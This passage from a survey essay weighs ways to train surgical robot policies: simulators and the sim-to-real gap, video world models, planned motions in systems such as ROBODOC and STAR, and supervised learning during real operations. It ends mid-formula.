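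The evidence that trial and error beats copying in these simulators is also mixed. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on SurRoL tasks. DEX, which combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning, picked up a needle in 98% of attempts, against 78% for BET, which only copies demonstrations. But BET passed the needle from one gripper to the other in 63% of attempts, against 56% for DEX.

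The standard for success can be lower in a simulator than in an operation. *SurgicAI* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a suturing simulator in which a policy passes the needle-placing stage if the needle's tip is within 5 millimetres of the entry hole. The researchers can tighten this threshold, but a surgeon joining two ends of a small duct could not work with stitches 5 millimetres off.

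### The sim-to-real gap

A policy that does well in a simulator usually does worse on a real robot. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap. It arises partly because simulated images lack the reflections, shadows and clutter of real ones, and partly because the real robot and tissue do not move as the simulator predicts.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows the size of the visual gap. They trained networks to mark the needle in an image and tested them on real photographs. The score was the area where the marked and true needle overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on 2,900 simulated images scored 0.06 and often marked the gripper as well. One trained on 100 real images scored 0.15. A network trained on 1,000 simulated images and 50 real ones scored 0.42, so the simulated images were useful mainly when combined with a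 few real ones.

The same group's robot test illustrates the physical gap. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning to lift a needle, then ran it on a real da Vinci Research Kit without further training. The researchers measured the needle's position by hand and entered it, so the robot did not have to find the needle. It still succeeded in only 10 of 20 attempts. Yu and colleagues blame the cables that move the instruments, which stretch on the real robot but not in the simulator. This is plausible, though they did not test it separately.

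### Randomised conditions

If nobody knows the right stiffness or lighting, the designer can train the policy on many. In domain randomisation, each simulated attempt gets its own settings ξ, for instance a certain stiffness, friction and brightness. Training then looks for the policy π with the best average result:

maximise E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

J(π, ξ) is the total reward that the policy collects under settings ξ, and E_ξ is the average over all the settings that the simulator might draw. If the real patient falls within the range of these settings, the policy has been trained on something similar. The range is hard to choose, because one that is too narrow may leave out the real patient, while one that is too wide forces the policy to handle tissue that doesn't exist and may make it slow and overly cautious.

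According to Shahid and colleagues, most studies of transfer from simulation used either randomisation or a method that changes the images. But Scheikl and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from randomising the look of their scene, so they translated the images instead.

### Translated images

Their 2022 experiment was, by their account, the first in which a policy trained on simulated images controlled a real surgical robot. A rectangle of yellow silicone, attached to a board, stood in for tissue and covered a red dot. The robot had to grasp the silicone and pull it back until the dot came into the camera's view.

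First, the researchers trained a network to turn simulated images into realistic ones. They collected about 279,000 photographs of the real robot performing the task 246 times under different lighting, and 109,000 images from the simulator. The two sets did not have to show the same moments. The network learned to make each patch of a translated image correspond to the patch in the same place in the original, so the gripper and the silicone stay where they were while their appearance changes. The policy then practised in the simulator, seeing only translated images.

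By the end of training, the system succeeded every time in simulation. When Scheikl and colleagues tested it on the real robot from 32 starting positions, it succeeded 16 times, or 50%.

They also ran two tests to find out where the losses came from. In one, a policy trained on plain simulated images moved the real arm, while a simulator copied the arm's position and supplied the images. It succeeded in all 32 attempts. In the other, the policy trained on translated images received translated images from the same set-up, and it succeeded in 25. The researchers concluded that the physical gap alone did little damage and that translation loses information that a policy needs to correct its movements. However, the policy in the first test saw only simulated silicone. The test therefore showed that it could cope with a real arm, but did not show whether it could cope with the way real silicone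 folds.

The method is also sensitive to camera position. The real camera had to be in exactly the same place as the simulated one, and some positions made the task impossible to learn even though a person could hardly tell them from positions that worked. But surgeons move the endoscope constantly during an operation.

### Masks that hide irrelevant detail

Another way to deal with the visual gap is to remove most of the image. Wang and colleagues, the Harvard group that also tested robots on following sutures, did this for a robot arm meant to hold a retractor, a metal instrument that keeps tissue aside, during open surgery. The arm would take over the retractor once the surgeon had placed it and keep it still, which is normally an assistant's job.

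A camera on the robot's wrist measures both colour and distance. A separate program finds the retractor in each image and blacks out everything else. The policy therefore receives much the same picture of a retractor on a black background in a simulator, a laboratory or an operating theatre. It also receives the angle of the retractor's flat surface, which the computer calculates from the distance readings.

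All the training took place in simulation. A program with access to the retractor's exact position produced 500 demonstrations, then 1,000 recoveries by knocking the simulated arm 3 to 8 centimetres off course, or less when the arm was already well on its way, and planning a new path from there. Staging mistakes in a simulator takes almost none of the human time needed to stage them on a pig organ. The researchers used these 1,500 examples to adapt π0, the general robot model that had done best in their suture tests.

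For the real-world test, two surgeons each chose 25 positions for the retractor in an artificial abdomen. The researchers recreated the same 50 positions for every version of the system.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real robot | Retraction preserved on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without recoveries | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Without a straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
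| Without smoothed movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without the mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The version without the mask ranked third of the eight main versions in simulation but last on the real robot. A team that chose between designs by their simulated scores could easily have concluded that the mask was unnecessary. Without the recoveries, the robot still grasped the retractor in most attempts, but it usually disturbed the tissue.

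The system also preserved the retraction in 64% of attempts with a new retractor that had a similar flat handle, and in 50% with a new one that had a round handle.

These are the best published results for a policy trained entirely in simulation on a task shared with a surgeon, but they support a narrower claim than supporters of trial and error make. The policy copied a scripted expert instead of learning by reinforcement. The simulator contained only a retractor on a springy mount and no soft tissue, which is the hardest part of surgery to simulate. With 50 attempts, a measured rate of 78% is consistent with a true rate of about 65% to 87%.

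### How far simulator-trained policies have gone

In 2025, Yonghao Long and colleagues, from the group behind SurRoL, reported in *Science Robotics* that they had used policies trained in simulation on a live animal, for pulling back tissue, picking up gauze and placing clips. *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the policies as trained by imitation learning and transferred zero-shot, meaning with no further training on the real robot. If that is right, the result is better evidence for training in simulation than for learning by trial and error.

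A live animal is a much harder test than a silicone phantom because it breathes and bleeds. The three tasks are short, though, and a robot that misses a piece of gauze can try again. Clipping is the most demanding of the three because a clip on the wrong duct can do serious harm. A trial like this shows that transfer to living tissue is possible, but it would take hundreds of attempts to show that serious errors are rare.

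Only seven of the 220 studies reviewed by Shahid and colleagues compared performance in simulation with performance on a real system. The tasks were cutting, retraction and steering a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels. Success rates on the real system ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10 points higher. The silicone experiment, where the success rate fell from 100% in simulation to 50% on the robot, is at the bottom of that range. Where studies measured positions, the average error in reality was within 0.61 millimetres of the error in simulation.

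Seven studies tested policies both in simulation and on real robots, and others used real robots without a matching test in simulation. But Shahid and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence still comes from simulation alone. With only seven comparisons, which used different tasks and measures, nobody can yet predict how much worse a new policy will perform on a real robot than in simulation.

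### Simulators that learn from video

Researchers can train a world model to predict what the camera will show next, instead of writing down the physics of tissue. The network learns from recordings how gallbladders usually move when an instrument pulls on them, so nobody has to enter their stiffness.

Zbinden and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, built one to test policies. They started from Cosmos, NVIDIA's general model for predicting video, and trained it further on recordings from a da Vinci Research Kit. A test goes like this:

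1. The policy receives a real camera image as its starting point and returns a series of movements.
2. The world model takes the image and the first twelve movements, which cover 1.2 seconds, and generates the twelve images that it predicts will follow.
3. The last of those images goes back to the policy, which returns new movements, and the cycle repeats. A long task takes more than 80 rounds.
4. Another network examines the finished video and labels it a success or a failure.

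This saves a lot of work, because on a real robot someone has to calibrate the arms and cameras, put the needle back after every attempt and run the tests one at a time. But each simulated round starts from an image the model generated, so a small error, such as a needle drawn slightly out of place, can grow over the following rounds.

World models can also produce training data. He et al. adapted a Cosmos model using 2,447 short clips from eight kinds of operation, each with a written description. The adapted model, first called SurgWorld, takes one image and a sentence and generates a video, such as one of a needle passing through tissue. A second network estimates the instrument movements between frames of this video. The policy then trains on these artificial demonstrations along with real ones.

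Generated video can be convincing but wrong. When He and colleagues gave the original Cosmos model a surgical image with no instruments in it, the model added an instrument of the wrong kind. Training the model on detailed descriptions made its videos more accurate.

The evidence that the artificial demonstrations help is also limited. The researchers collected 60 real demonstrations of picking up a needle and handing it over on a rubber pad. Policies trained with the generated videos predicted the recorded movements more accurately than policies trained without them. But this comparison measured only prediction error on recorded data, so it does not show that the policies would succeed more often.

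*Surgical WAM* provides the missing kind of test, though in a simulator. Bao and colleagues combined the world model and the policy in one network, which predicts the next images and the movements that lead to them. The network first learns only to predict images, using surgical video without recorded movements. For this stage, the researchers reused the model of He and colleagues. The network then learns from 10,000 demonstrations with recorded movements. In use, it predicts 16 movements, carries out four and then predicts again from new images.

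On four SurRoL tasks, the average success rate was 63.5% without the video stage and 77.8% with it. The largest gain, 22 points, came in a task where two arms pass a block between them. These results support the idea that ordinary surgical video can replace some of the expensive recordings.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because it depends on when training stops. In a further comparison, the network with the video stage reached 86% after 80,000 training steps but fell to 34% after 120,000, apparently because it had begun to memorise its demonstrations. The network without the video stage improved more slowly but reached 79% after 160,000 steps. If training stops at each network's best point, the advantage shrinks from about 20 percentage points to seven. Bao and colleagues saw the same trend with JIGSAWS recordings of a real da Vinci, but did not use the network to control a real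 robot.

### Can a model trained on successes predict an injury?

The most serious objection to learned simulators is that researchers need them to show what happens when a robot makes a mistake, but they learn from recordings of surgery that contain few mistakes. Recorded bile duct injuries are so rare that the simulator has little basis for predicting what happens when a policy puts a clip on the common bile duct. It may generate what usually follows a clip, which is the next step of a successful operation, and the policy then gets a good score for a serious error.

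The gallbladder recordings that Zbinden and colleagues used fit this description. They contain 16,506 short episodes on pig organs, about 18 hours in all, and every episode is either a success or a recovery from a small mistake. They come from the SRT-H project, whose demonstrators mimed most of the cuts, so the data contain few correct cuts and no wrong ones.

How much this matters depends on what the simulator is for. Suppose a policy injures the organ in 10% of attempts, and the world model shows half of those injuries as successes. The simulated success rate is then 95% instead of 90%. If the model inflates every policy's success rate equally, researchers can still tell which policy is best. Reinforcement learning inside the model is more dangerous, because training favours whatever scores well. Over many rounds, the policy would drift towards the mistakes that the model shows as successes.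 He and colleagues mention a system called GAS that already uses a world model and reinforcement learning to teach a robot to grasp objects.

Zbinden and colleagues, who developed the NVIDIA simulator, want to use it to pick out the most promising policies before anyone runs them on a robot, and they say that real tests remain essential as the final step. Yee and colleagues similarly used a simulator to choose a policy for their rabbits. Zbinden and colleagues note that hand-built simulators have errors too, since someone has to specify the properties of every tissue. They agree that failures belong in the data. Their other dataset, 13 hours of needle and knot-tying tasks on a practice pad, includes failed attempts, and they report a preliminary experiment in which these were important for an accurate simulation.

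The researchers also checked simulated scores against real ones. They trained several policies, ran each one ten times per task on a real da Vinci Research Kit, then ran them in the world model from the same starting images. On the practice pad, simulated and real success rates correlated strongly. For the pig gallbladders, they describe the agreement as promising and the experiment as preliminary.

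This evidence is useful but limited. On the scale that the researchers cite, a "strong" correlation is normally one between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves a third or more of the variation in real success unexplained. Success rates based on ten attempts are also imprecise, because a policy that succeeds half the time will quite often succeed in three attempts or in seven. Correlation also doesn't show whether the simulator's scores are too high or too low overall. A simulator that adds 20 percentage points to every policy's score would correlate perfectly with reality and still badly underestimate the risk to a patient, which is why Zbinden and colleagues also calculate the average bias. Most importantly, the better-tested comparison was on a practice pad, where the worst outcome is a dropped needle.

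Researchers could reduce the circularity by deliberately injuring organs from dead pigs and recording the results. A demonstrator could clip the wrong duct, tear the gallbladder or cut into the liver without harming anyone. This would be expensive, because each serious injury uses up an organ that might otherwise supply hundreds of demonstrations. Dead organs also do not bleed, so a world model trained on these recordings would still have no examples of blood from an artery blocking the camera's view.

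## The case for planned motions instead of learned ones

A robot does not have to practise on anyone if engineers can calculate its movements. In a planned system, a program locates the tissue in the camera images and computes a path for the instrument from rules that people wrote. Neural networks may help to find the tissue, but they do not choose the movements. The main advantage is that an engineer can read the rules, and a surgeon can look at the path before the robot follows it. The first robots to cut tissue in patients by themselves also used planned motions.

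### Augmented dexterity

In October 2024, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, and Gary Guthart, then chief executive of Intuitive, argued in *Science Robotics* for "augmented dexterity." *STITCH* (2024), which presents a suturing system from Goldberg's laboratory, describes this as a robot performing a subtask while a surgeon watches closely, ready to take over immediately. According to CITRIS's *Goldberg proposes robot-assisted surgery in new paper*, the robot would draw its planned movements over the live image, and the surgeon would give final approval.

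In their abstract, reproduced in SurgRob's *Article intro* (2024), Goldberg and Guthart write that dexterity often separates good surgeons from great ones, and that this kind of help could raise the good ones to the level of the best. The abstract reports no trial results, and Intuitive would profit from such a product.

The name is partly a matter of presentation. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) calls it a "palatable alternative" to the older term "supervised autonomy". A surgeon could supervise a learned policy in the same way instead of planned movements, and *MACAW* (2026) notes that some groups are exploring this. But most systems built so far have separate modules for perception, planning and control, with explicit rules for moving from one step to the next.

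Goldberg's group, for example, programmed a robot to cut tissue phantoms and remove fragments from them, imitating debridement, the removal of damaged tissue. The researchers divided an expert's demonstration into short movements and arranged them in a finite state machine, which is a list of steps (such as approaching, grasping and lifting a fragment) with a condition for leaving each one. A person set some of these conditions as thresholds, for instance on the colour that indicates a fragment. Robohub's *Autonomous robot surgery on deformable tissue phantoms* (2014) describes how the robot then ran the program repeatedly to tune its numbers. So even this planned system used a demonstration and some trial and error, but only to set a short list of values that an engineer could read afterwards.

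A program like this is much easier to verify than a neural network. A program with ten steps has at most 90 possible transitions from one step to another, and an engineer can check each of them, for example to make sure the robot never goes from grasping to cutting without the surgeon's confirmation. Paolo Fiorini's group in Verona has built planners that choose the next action from written logical rules, so a supervisor can see why the robot chose it. In both cases, verification covers only what the program does with the information it receives. If the perception module mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct, a verified program will still cut the wrong duct.

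Planned systems do very well with rigid objects, which, unlike tissue, do not stretch or bleed. *MACAW* cites a da Vinci Research Kit that moved small blocks between pegs, a standard exercise for trainee surgeons, with a 100% success rate in three versions of the task. The robot outperformed human users, including a trained surgeon. Deep learning helped calibrate the arm, whose position readings are imprecise.

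### What ROBODOC did in patients

Planned motions suit bone best because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. ROBODOC, a robot from California that surgeons began using in the 1990s, prepared the thighbone for an artificial hip. Before the operation, the surgeon used a scan and a planning computer to choose the implant and its position. In the operating theatre, staff clamped the leg in a rigid holder, and the robot moved the cutter by itself to mill a cavity for the implant's stem. The surgeon exposed the joint and placed the socket by hand.

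Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) compared robotic with manual hip replacement in 154 German patients. According to *Evidence for robots*, surgeons had to continue 18% of the attempted robotic operations by hand because the system failed. That left 61 patients with a robotic implantation and 80 with a manual one. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that the new hip dislocated in 11 of the robotic patients (18%) and three of the manual patients (4%). Nine robotic patients (15%) and two manual patients (3%) needed another operation on the implant.

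These groups leave out the patients whose robotic operations failed, so they no longer match the original random assignment. Still, the difference is large, and it probably has little to do with how accurately the robot milled. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, a meta-analysis, found more dislocations with robots but notes that these robots prepared only the thighbone.

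Damage to the muscles that steady the hip is one possible explanation. The meta-analysis cites a study in which 61% of robotic patients and 26% of manual patients later had a sign of weakness in these muscles. The rigid leg holder could contribute, but *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* compared the walking of 25 patients from each group and found no significant difference in the relevant hip movement. Whatever the cause, ROBODOC's plan described the bone but not the surrounding muscles, so a patient could do badly even if the robot followed the plan exactly.

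The robot's one clear advantage was that it avoided hammering a rasp into the bone. In a trial by Nishihara and colleagues, surgeons who prepared the bone by hand fractured five thighbones, all in women.

Results with later hip robots look better. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* reviews a study of more than 16,000 patients in which 0.09% of those operated on with a robot returned to hospital with a dislocation, compared with 0.39% of those operated on without one. But the study matched patients rather than randomly assigning them, and the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* concludes that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations. With many of the newer robots, the surgeon also keeps a hand on the tool, so their results provide little evidence about autonomous cutting.

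### A knee robot and a cataract robot

Monogram Technologies, a Texas company that the implant maker Zimmer Biomet acquired in 2025, makes a robot that saws bone in knee surgery. As with ROBODOC, a plan based on a scan determines the shape of the cuts. The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version in March 2025. The company was still developing a version that would make the cuts entirely by itself, so the clearance is not evidence that an autonomous version works in patients.

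Soft tissue is harder, but the eye is an intermediate case because it is small and a surgeon can hold it nearly still. In October 2025, Horizon Surgical Systems, a spin-off from the University of California, Los Angeles, announced the first robotic cataract operations in people. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports that ten patients had the surgery, with no adverse events. The surgeon sat at a console near the patient and controlled the instruments that removed the clouded lens, then implanted an artificial one. In laboratory tests, the tool's tip was accurate to 0.053 millimetres.

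In Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, Uday Devgan, one of the two surgeons, says that he fully controlled the robot in five operations and that the other five combined his control with stretches in which he only supervised. The system uses AI to identify the tissues and guide the arms, based on images from a 3D camera and a scanner that captures structures below the surface of the eye. Krader does not specify which movements the robot made under supervision, or whether a planner or a learned policy produced them. The ten operations had no complications, but that result is compatible with a true complication rate as high as 26%. Devgan is nevertheless "100% certain" that he will see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons during his career.

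### How the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot sews

The most thorough test of planning in soft tissue is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, first built at Children's National hospital in Washington. STAR sews the two ends of a cut bowel back together, a procedure called anastomosis. The stitches have to be close and even, or the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen.

Bowel looks much the same everywhere and changes shape when anything touches it, so people first put small fluorescent markers on the tissue. A near-infrared camera detects these markers clearly, even through blood or a thin layer of tissue, but only in two dimensions. A second camera measures the shape of the surface as a point cloud, a large set of points in three dimensions. The computer projects each marker onto the cloud to find the marker's 3D position, then spaces the stitches along the surface between the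 markers.

In the 2016 version, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Autonomous Robot Tackles Soft-Tissue Surgery*, the marker camera took 30 images a second to detect movement, and the 3D camera took ten a second to update the shape. A robot arm with a motorised sewing tool placed the stitches, and force sensors helped it tension the thread. The team programmed the robot with a consensus of good surgical technique, so it did not learn to sew from examples.

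The laparoscopic version follows these steps, as Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*:

1. A neural network watches the markers and detects the pause at the end of each breath. The 3D camera measures the tissue during a pause, because movement would blur the result.
2. The planner proposes two sets of stitches, one evenly spaced and one with extra stitches at the corners. It checks whether the tool would collide with tissue and discards unusable plans.
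3. The operator chooses a plan. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
4. The robot takes another image. If any marker has moved more than 3 millimetres, it recommends a new plan. Otherwise, it suggests continuing with the old one.
5. If a stitch misses one of the two layers of tissue, the operator shifts the tool slightly and has the robot repeat it.

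The tool also has to arrive while the tissue is still. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), gives the rule for when it should set off:

t_start = nT − d/v

Here T is the length of one breath, d the distance to the tissue, v the tool's average speed, and n the smallest whole number that puts the start time in the future. At 14 breaths a minute, T is about 4.3 seconds. A tool 20 millimetres away, moving at 10 millimetres a second, needs two seconds to arrive, so it leaves about 2.3 seconds into the breath. An engineer can check this rule by hand, which nobody can do for a learned policy with millions of parameters.

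The network that detects the pause shows why people who favor planned motions often accept learning in perception. It was right in 92% of tests on artificial bowel, compared with 76% for the better of two conventional methods, which applied a threshold to movement in the image. In images from live pigs, the network was right 90% of the time.

### The pig studies of 2016 and 2022

In the 2016 study, STAR sewed dead pig tissue, and the researchers compared its work with that of surgeons sewing by hand, laparoscopically and with the da Vinci. STAR then stitched bowel back together in four living pigs. *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, from Children's National, reports that all four pigs survived without complications and that STAR's stitches were more even than the surgeons' and withstood higher pressure. The fastest robotic operation took 35 minutes,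 while the surgeon who operated on a pig by hand took eight.

Strickland reported in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that researchers helped the robot in about 40% of trials. Saeidi and colleagues later reported that STAR completed 57.8% of its stitches without an adjustment. The bowel also lay outside the pig's body in a fixture, and the system did not account for breathing. This setting was much easier than Axel Krieger, STAR's technical lead, suggested at the time when he said the robot could detect "arbitrary tissue motions" and adjust automatically.

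For the 2022 study, the team moved the operation inside the abdomen. They first tested STAR on artificial bowel that moved 3 millimetres to imitate breathing, and they shifted the tissue three times during each test. Four surgeons did the same task with hand-held laparoscopic tools and with a da Vinci robot. STAR then operated on four live pigs, and a fifth pig had manual surgery for comparison.

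| | STAR, artificial bowel | Laparoscopy, artificial bowel | da Vinci, artificial bowel | STAR, live pigs | Laparoscopy, live pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels joined | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 | 86 | 21 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% | not given | not given |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |

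STAR's spacing was the most even, but the comparison of corrections makes it look better than it should. The surgeons corrected themselves, by putting the needle in and immediately pulling it out again, while STAR relied on a human operator to notice a badly placed needle and move it.

In the live pigs, STAR placed 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, down from 83% on artificial bowel. Each pig needed between four and eleven corrections. The team had also limited the robot's independence for safety, so a person fine-tuned its starting position and approved every firing of the needle. A surgeon had already cut the bowel, hung up the two ends with temporary stitches and attached the markers. STAR itself worked out where each stitch should go, how to get there, when to move and whether the tissue had shifted too far.

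All the pigs survived the planned week, and the wounds healed much as they did in the comparison animal. The researchers then removed the joined bowel and raised the pressure inside it to at most 1.2 pounds per square inch. Two of STAR's four joins and the surgeon's single join held at that pressure. STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks, but the results do not establish that, because two of STAR's four joins leaked early and there was only one animal for comparison.

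Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, told Strickland that the task in the 2016 study did not justify such elaborate equipment because staplers already do much of this work in seconds. The STAR team regarded the study as a proof of concept.

### When soft tissue departs from the plan

Researchers who favour learning object that people cannot write a rule for everything soft tissue does. Tissue swells, slips out of the grasper, bleeds over the landmark the program relies on, or has an unusual shape. Several of these can happen at once. If ten things can each be normal or abnormal, there are 1,024 combinations, and a rule that works for one may be wrong for another. A policy trained on varied demonstrations might respond sensibly to a combination that nobody listed.

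STAR's results support part of this objection. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections in live pigs to causes including swollen tissue that no longer fitted the tool's jaw, gas leaking from the abdomen, differences in the animals' size and a tool that bent at the opening. They also acknowledge that the robot works only if people position the bowel correctly within a certain region. Krieger has since turned to learned policies with SRT-H. That change may also support the objection, but no published experiment has run STAR and SRT-H on the same task.

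Defenders of planning can reply that a planned robot does not need to solve every problem if it can detect that something is wrong and stop. STAR stops when a marker moves more than 3 millimetres. A learned policy normally outputs a movement whatever the image shows, unless its designers add a separate check. Engineers can also trace a planned robot's mistake to a particular measurement or rule and correct it without retraining everything else.

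This reply is convincing for problems that the sensors measure. STAR could detect that a marker had moved, but it had no sensor to tell whether both layers of bowel were inside the jaw before the needle fired, so a person had to watch for that. It also could not measure the force at the tip of the tool, because the opening in the abdomen also pushed on the shaft. Stopping is safe only if waiting is safe, and when a robot halts beside a bleeding artery, the surgeon has to take over during an emergency.

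Better perception could remove some of the preparation. The STAR team trained two networks to find the corners of the bowel without markers. Their average error was 2.6 pixels, within the 11 pixels the team considered acceptable. But the training and test images came from the same 45-second video of one artificial bowel, and there were only 25 test images, so the result does not show that the networks would work in a patient.

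### Fixed limits on a learned policy

A robot can combine the two approaches by using a learned policy for the movements and a fixed program to restrict them. For example, the safety filter of Hu and colleagues changes a policy's commands near a forbidden zone, and the policy in the rabbit study also had limits. Other limits are simpler. STAR's control software makes the tool pivot at the opening in the abdomen, so no plan can drag it sideways through the abdominal wall. The same software could restrict a learned policy. A speed limit would help too. If the instrument moves at 5 millimetres a second, a surgeon who needs half a second to react can stop it within 2.5 millimetres, provided the robot halts at once.

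A tighter arrangement would let the planner choose the movement and allow the policy only a small correction c:

u = u_plan + c, with |c| ≤ δ

The robot then carries out u, which can never be more than δ away from a movement the surgeon has approved. Judging by STAR's records, δ would probably be hard to choose. The operator's corrections in live pigs averaged 3.9 millimetres and reached 8.2. A limit of 1 millimetre would have been too small for a learned correction to fix most of those errors, whereas a limit of 8 millimetres would have let it move the needle past the neighbouring stitches, which were only 3 millimetres apart.

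Designers can restrict when the robot may act instead of restricting distances. *AGRO-SUVIDE* automatically divides a single expert demonstration of debridement into skills. It gives each skill explicit conditions, based on the camera image and the instruments' positions, that must hold before and after it. A person can read those conditions even though a program extracted the skills. In *SuFIA* (2024), a language model plans the subtask using separate perception modules, and the system returns control to the surgeon when it has too little information.

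A limit that protects a particular organ also depends on locating that organ correctly. If the controller gets the position of the common bile duct from the same network that misidentified it for the policy, it will protect the wrong structure.

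## The case for learning during supervised operations

Recordings, simulators and planned motions all keep an unskilled robot away from patients, but each leaves out part of what a patient's body does. Dead organs do not bleed, and laboratory pigs are usually young and healthy, whereas most people who have their gallbladder removed have gallstones, often with inflamed tissue. A simulator reproduces only tissue behaviour that someone has measured or recorded. So even a researcher who rejects trial and error on patients can argue that a robot must do the last part of its learning in hospital, as surgeons do.

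### What a robot might learn only in hospital

Rare anatomy is the clearest example of what a robot could learn from hospital operations but would probably miss in a laboratory. Suppose a dangerous arrangement of the bile ducts occurs in one patient in 1,000. The SRT-H team used 34 organs for its published dataset, and a sample of that size has about a 3% chance of including the arrangement. A million hospital operations would include about 1,000 patients who have it.

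Living tissue also behaves differently from its substitutes. STAR placed fewer stitches correctly on the first attempt in live pigs than on artificial bowel. Human tissue scarred by earlier surgery may differ just as much from pig tissue, and nobody can measure that difference without operating on people.

Hospitals already accept that surgeons learn on patients. *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Moore and Bennett, 1995) analysed 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals by 55 surgeons. Fifteen bile duct injuries occurred, 90% of them within a surgeon's first 30 operations. A regression model estimated the risk of injury at 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth, though these percentages are rough because there were only 15 injuries. Assuming every surgeon did at least 30 operations, the raw counts give an injury rate of about 0.8% in the first 30 and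 about 0.02% after that.

Each surgeon has to go through this learning period, while engineers can copy a robot's policy to other robots. If a new surgeon's risk of causing an injury falls from 1.7% to 0.17% over the first 50 operations, by the same proportion each time, that surgeon causes on average about 0.25 more injuries than one whose risk is 0.17% throughout. A thousand new surgeons would cause about 250 additional injuries. A robot that learned at the same rate would also cause about 0.25 additional injuries on average, but a thousand other robots could then use its finished policy.

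### How far the comparison with trainees holds

The surgeons in Moore and Bennett's study were already in practice when they took up the new technique, and they knew how to recognise organs, stop bleeding and switch to open surgery. So 1.7% is the starting risk of an expert who has changed tools. A robot would probably also learn much more slowly. The SRT-H team recorded thousands of demonstrations for a single phase of the operation.

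The medical profession did not accept those early injuries either. Gibbs and Auerbach write in *Learning Curves for New Procedures* that hospitals adopted keyhole gallbladder surgery without good evidence that it was safe. After several deaths and complications, New York State's health department issued guidelines on which surgeons should be allowed to perform it. Trainees now learn the operation under an experienced surgeon's direct supervision, and early injuries have become much less of a problem.

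Trainees also do not act at random. A trainee who clips the wrong duct has mistaken it for the right one. Clipping a duct just to see what would happen would be grounds for dismissal. The comparison with trainees therefore supports letting a robot attempt what it has already learned to do, but not letting it explore.

A trainee surgeon has a conscience and could lose their licence, so they have reason to stop and ask for help when they are worried. A robot's control policy has no such motive, so its designers must add a measure of uncertainty and make the robot stop when that measure is high. Patients also need new surgeons to replace those who retire, whereas a hospital with enough surgeons can manage without a robot.

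Copying can also spread mistakes. A surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients and perhaps those of a few students, but a faulty update could harm patients across a whole fleet of robots. Surgeons perform about 8,600 da Vinci operations a day. If a fleet of learning robots performed as many, and an update caused one additional injury per 1,000 operations, about nine more patients would be injured each day. Some bile leaks appear only days after surgery, so dozens of people could be hurt before anyone suspected the update.

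### Four ways of learning on patients

"Learning on patients" can refer to four activities with very different risks.

| Activity | Who moves the instruments | Added physical risk | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The surgeon | Almost none | To the use of the data |
| Silent prediction | The surgeon | Almost none, if the surgeon cannot see the predictions | To the use of the data, including for research |
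| Supervised action | The robot, while a surgeon watches | Robot errors that the surgeon does not catch in time | To the robot's role and, separately, to the use of the data |
| Exploration | The robot, which deliberately varies its movements | The same, plus the harm from actions the robot tries out | To both, but consent alone cannot justify the risk |

The main risk of recording is to privacy. Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, recommend tiered consent, which lets patients accept AI in their operation but refuse to let anyone train algorithms on their data. Patients should learn how the hospital anonymizes the data, how long it keeps them and who will use them, and they should be able to change their minds later. Granados and colleagues also warn that constant recording could discourage surgeons from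 taking on high-risk cases. That would be bad for those patients and leave the robot with recordings of mostly easy operations.

In silent prediction, a computer runs the policy during an operation without connecting it to the robot's arms. The policy predicts the next movement from the live image while the surgeon operates as usual, and engineers later study the moments when the predicted movement differed from the surgeon's. Some differences are harmless, since there may be two good ways around a blood vessel, but others show that the policy misidentified the patient's anatomy.

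Silent prediction is well suited to testing for the most feared error in gallbladder surgery, clipping the wrong duct. Just before each clip, the policy could mark the duct it would choose. If it matched the surgeon in 1,000 patients in a row, engineers could rule out a disagreement rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence, without exposing anyone to the policy's mistakes. But the surgeon can be wrong too, so they would also have to check how the patients fared. Silent prediction also doesn't test how the policy responds to the results of its own movements. If the policy would have pulled the gallbladder too hard, the next image still shows the effect of the surgeon's gentler pull. Silent prediction therefore measures offline error and cannot show whether small errors would build up.

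Supervised action is the closest to a surgeon's training. The robot performs a step, the surgeon stops it or takes over if it goes wrong, and the correction becomes training data, as in DAgger. The risk to the patient is

injury rate = e × (1 − c)

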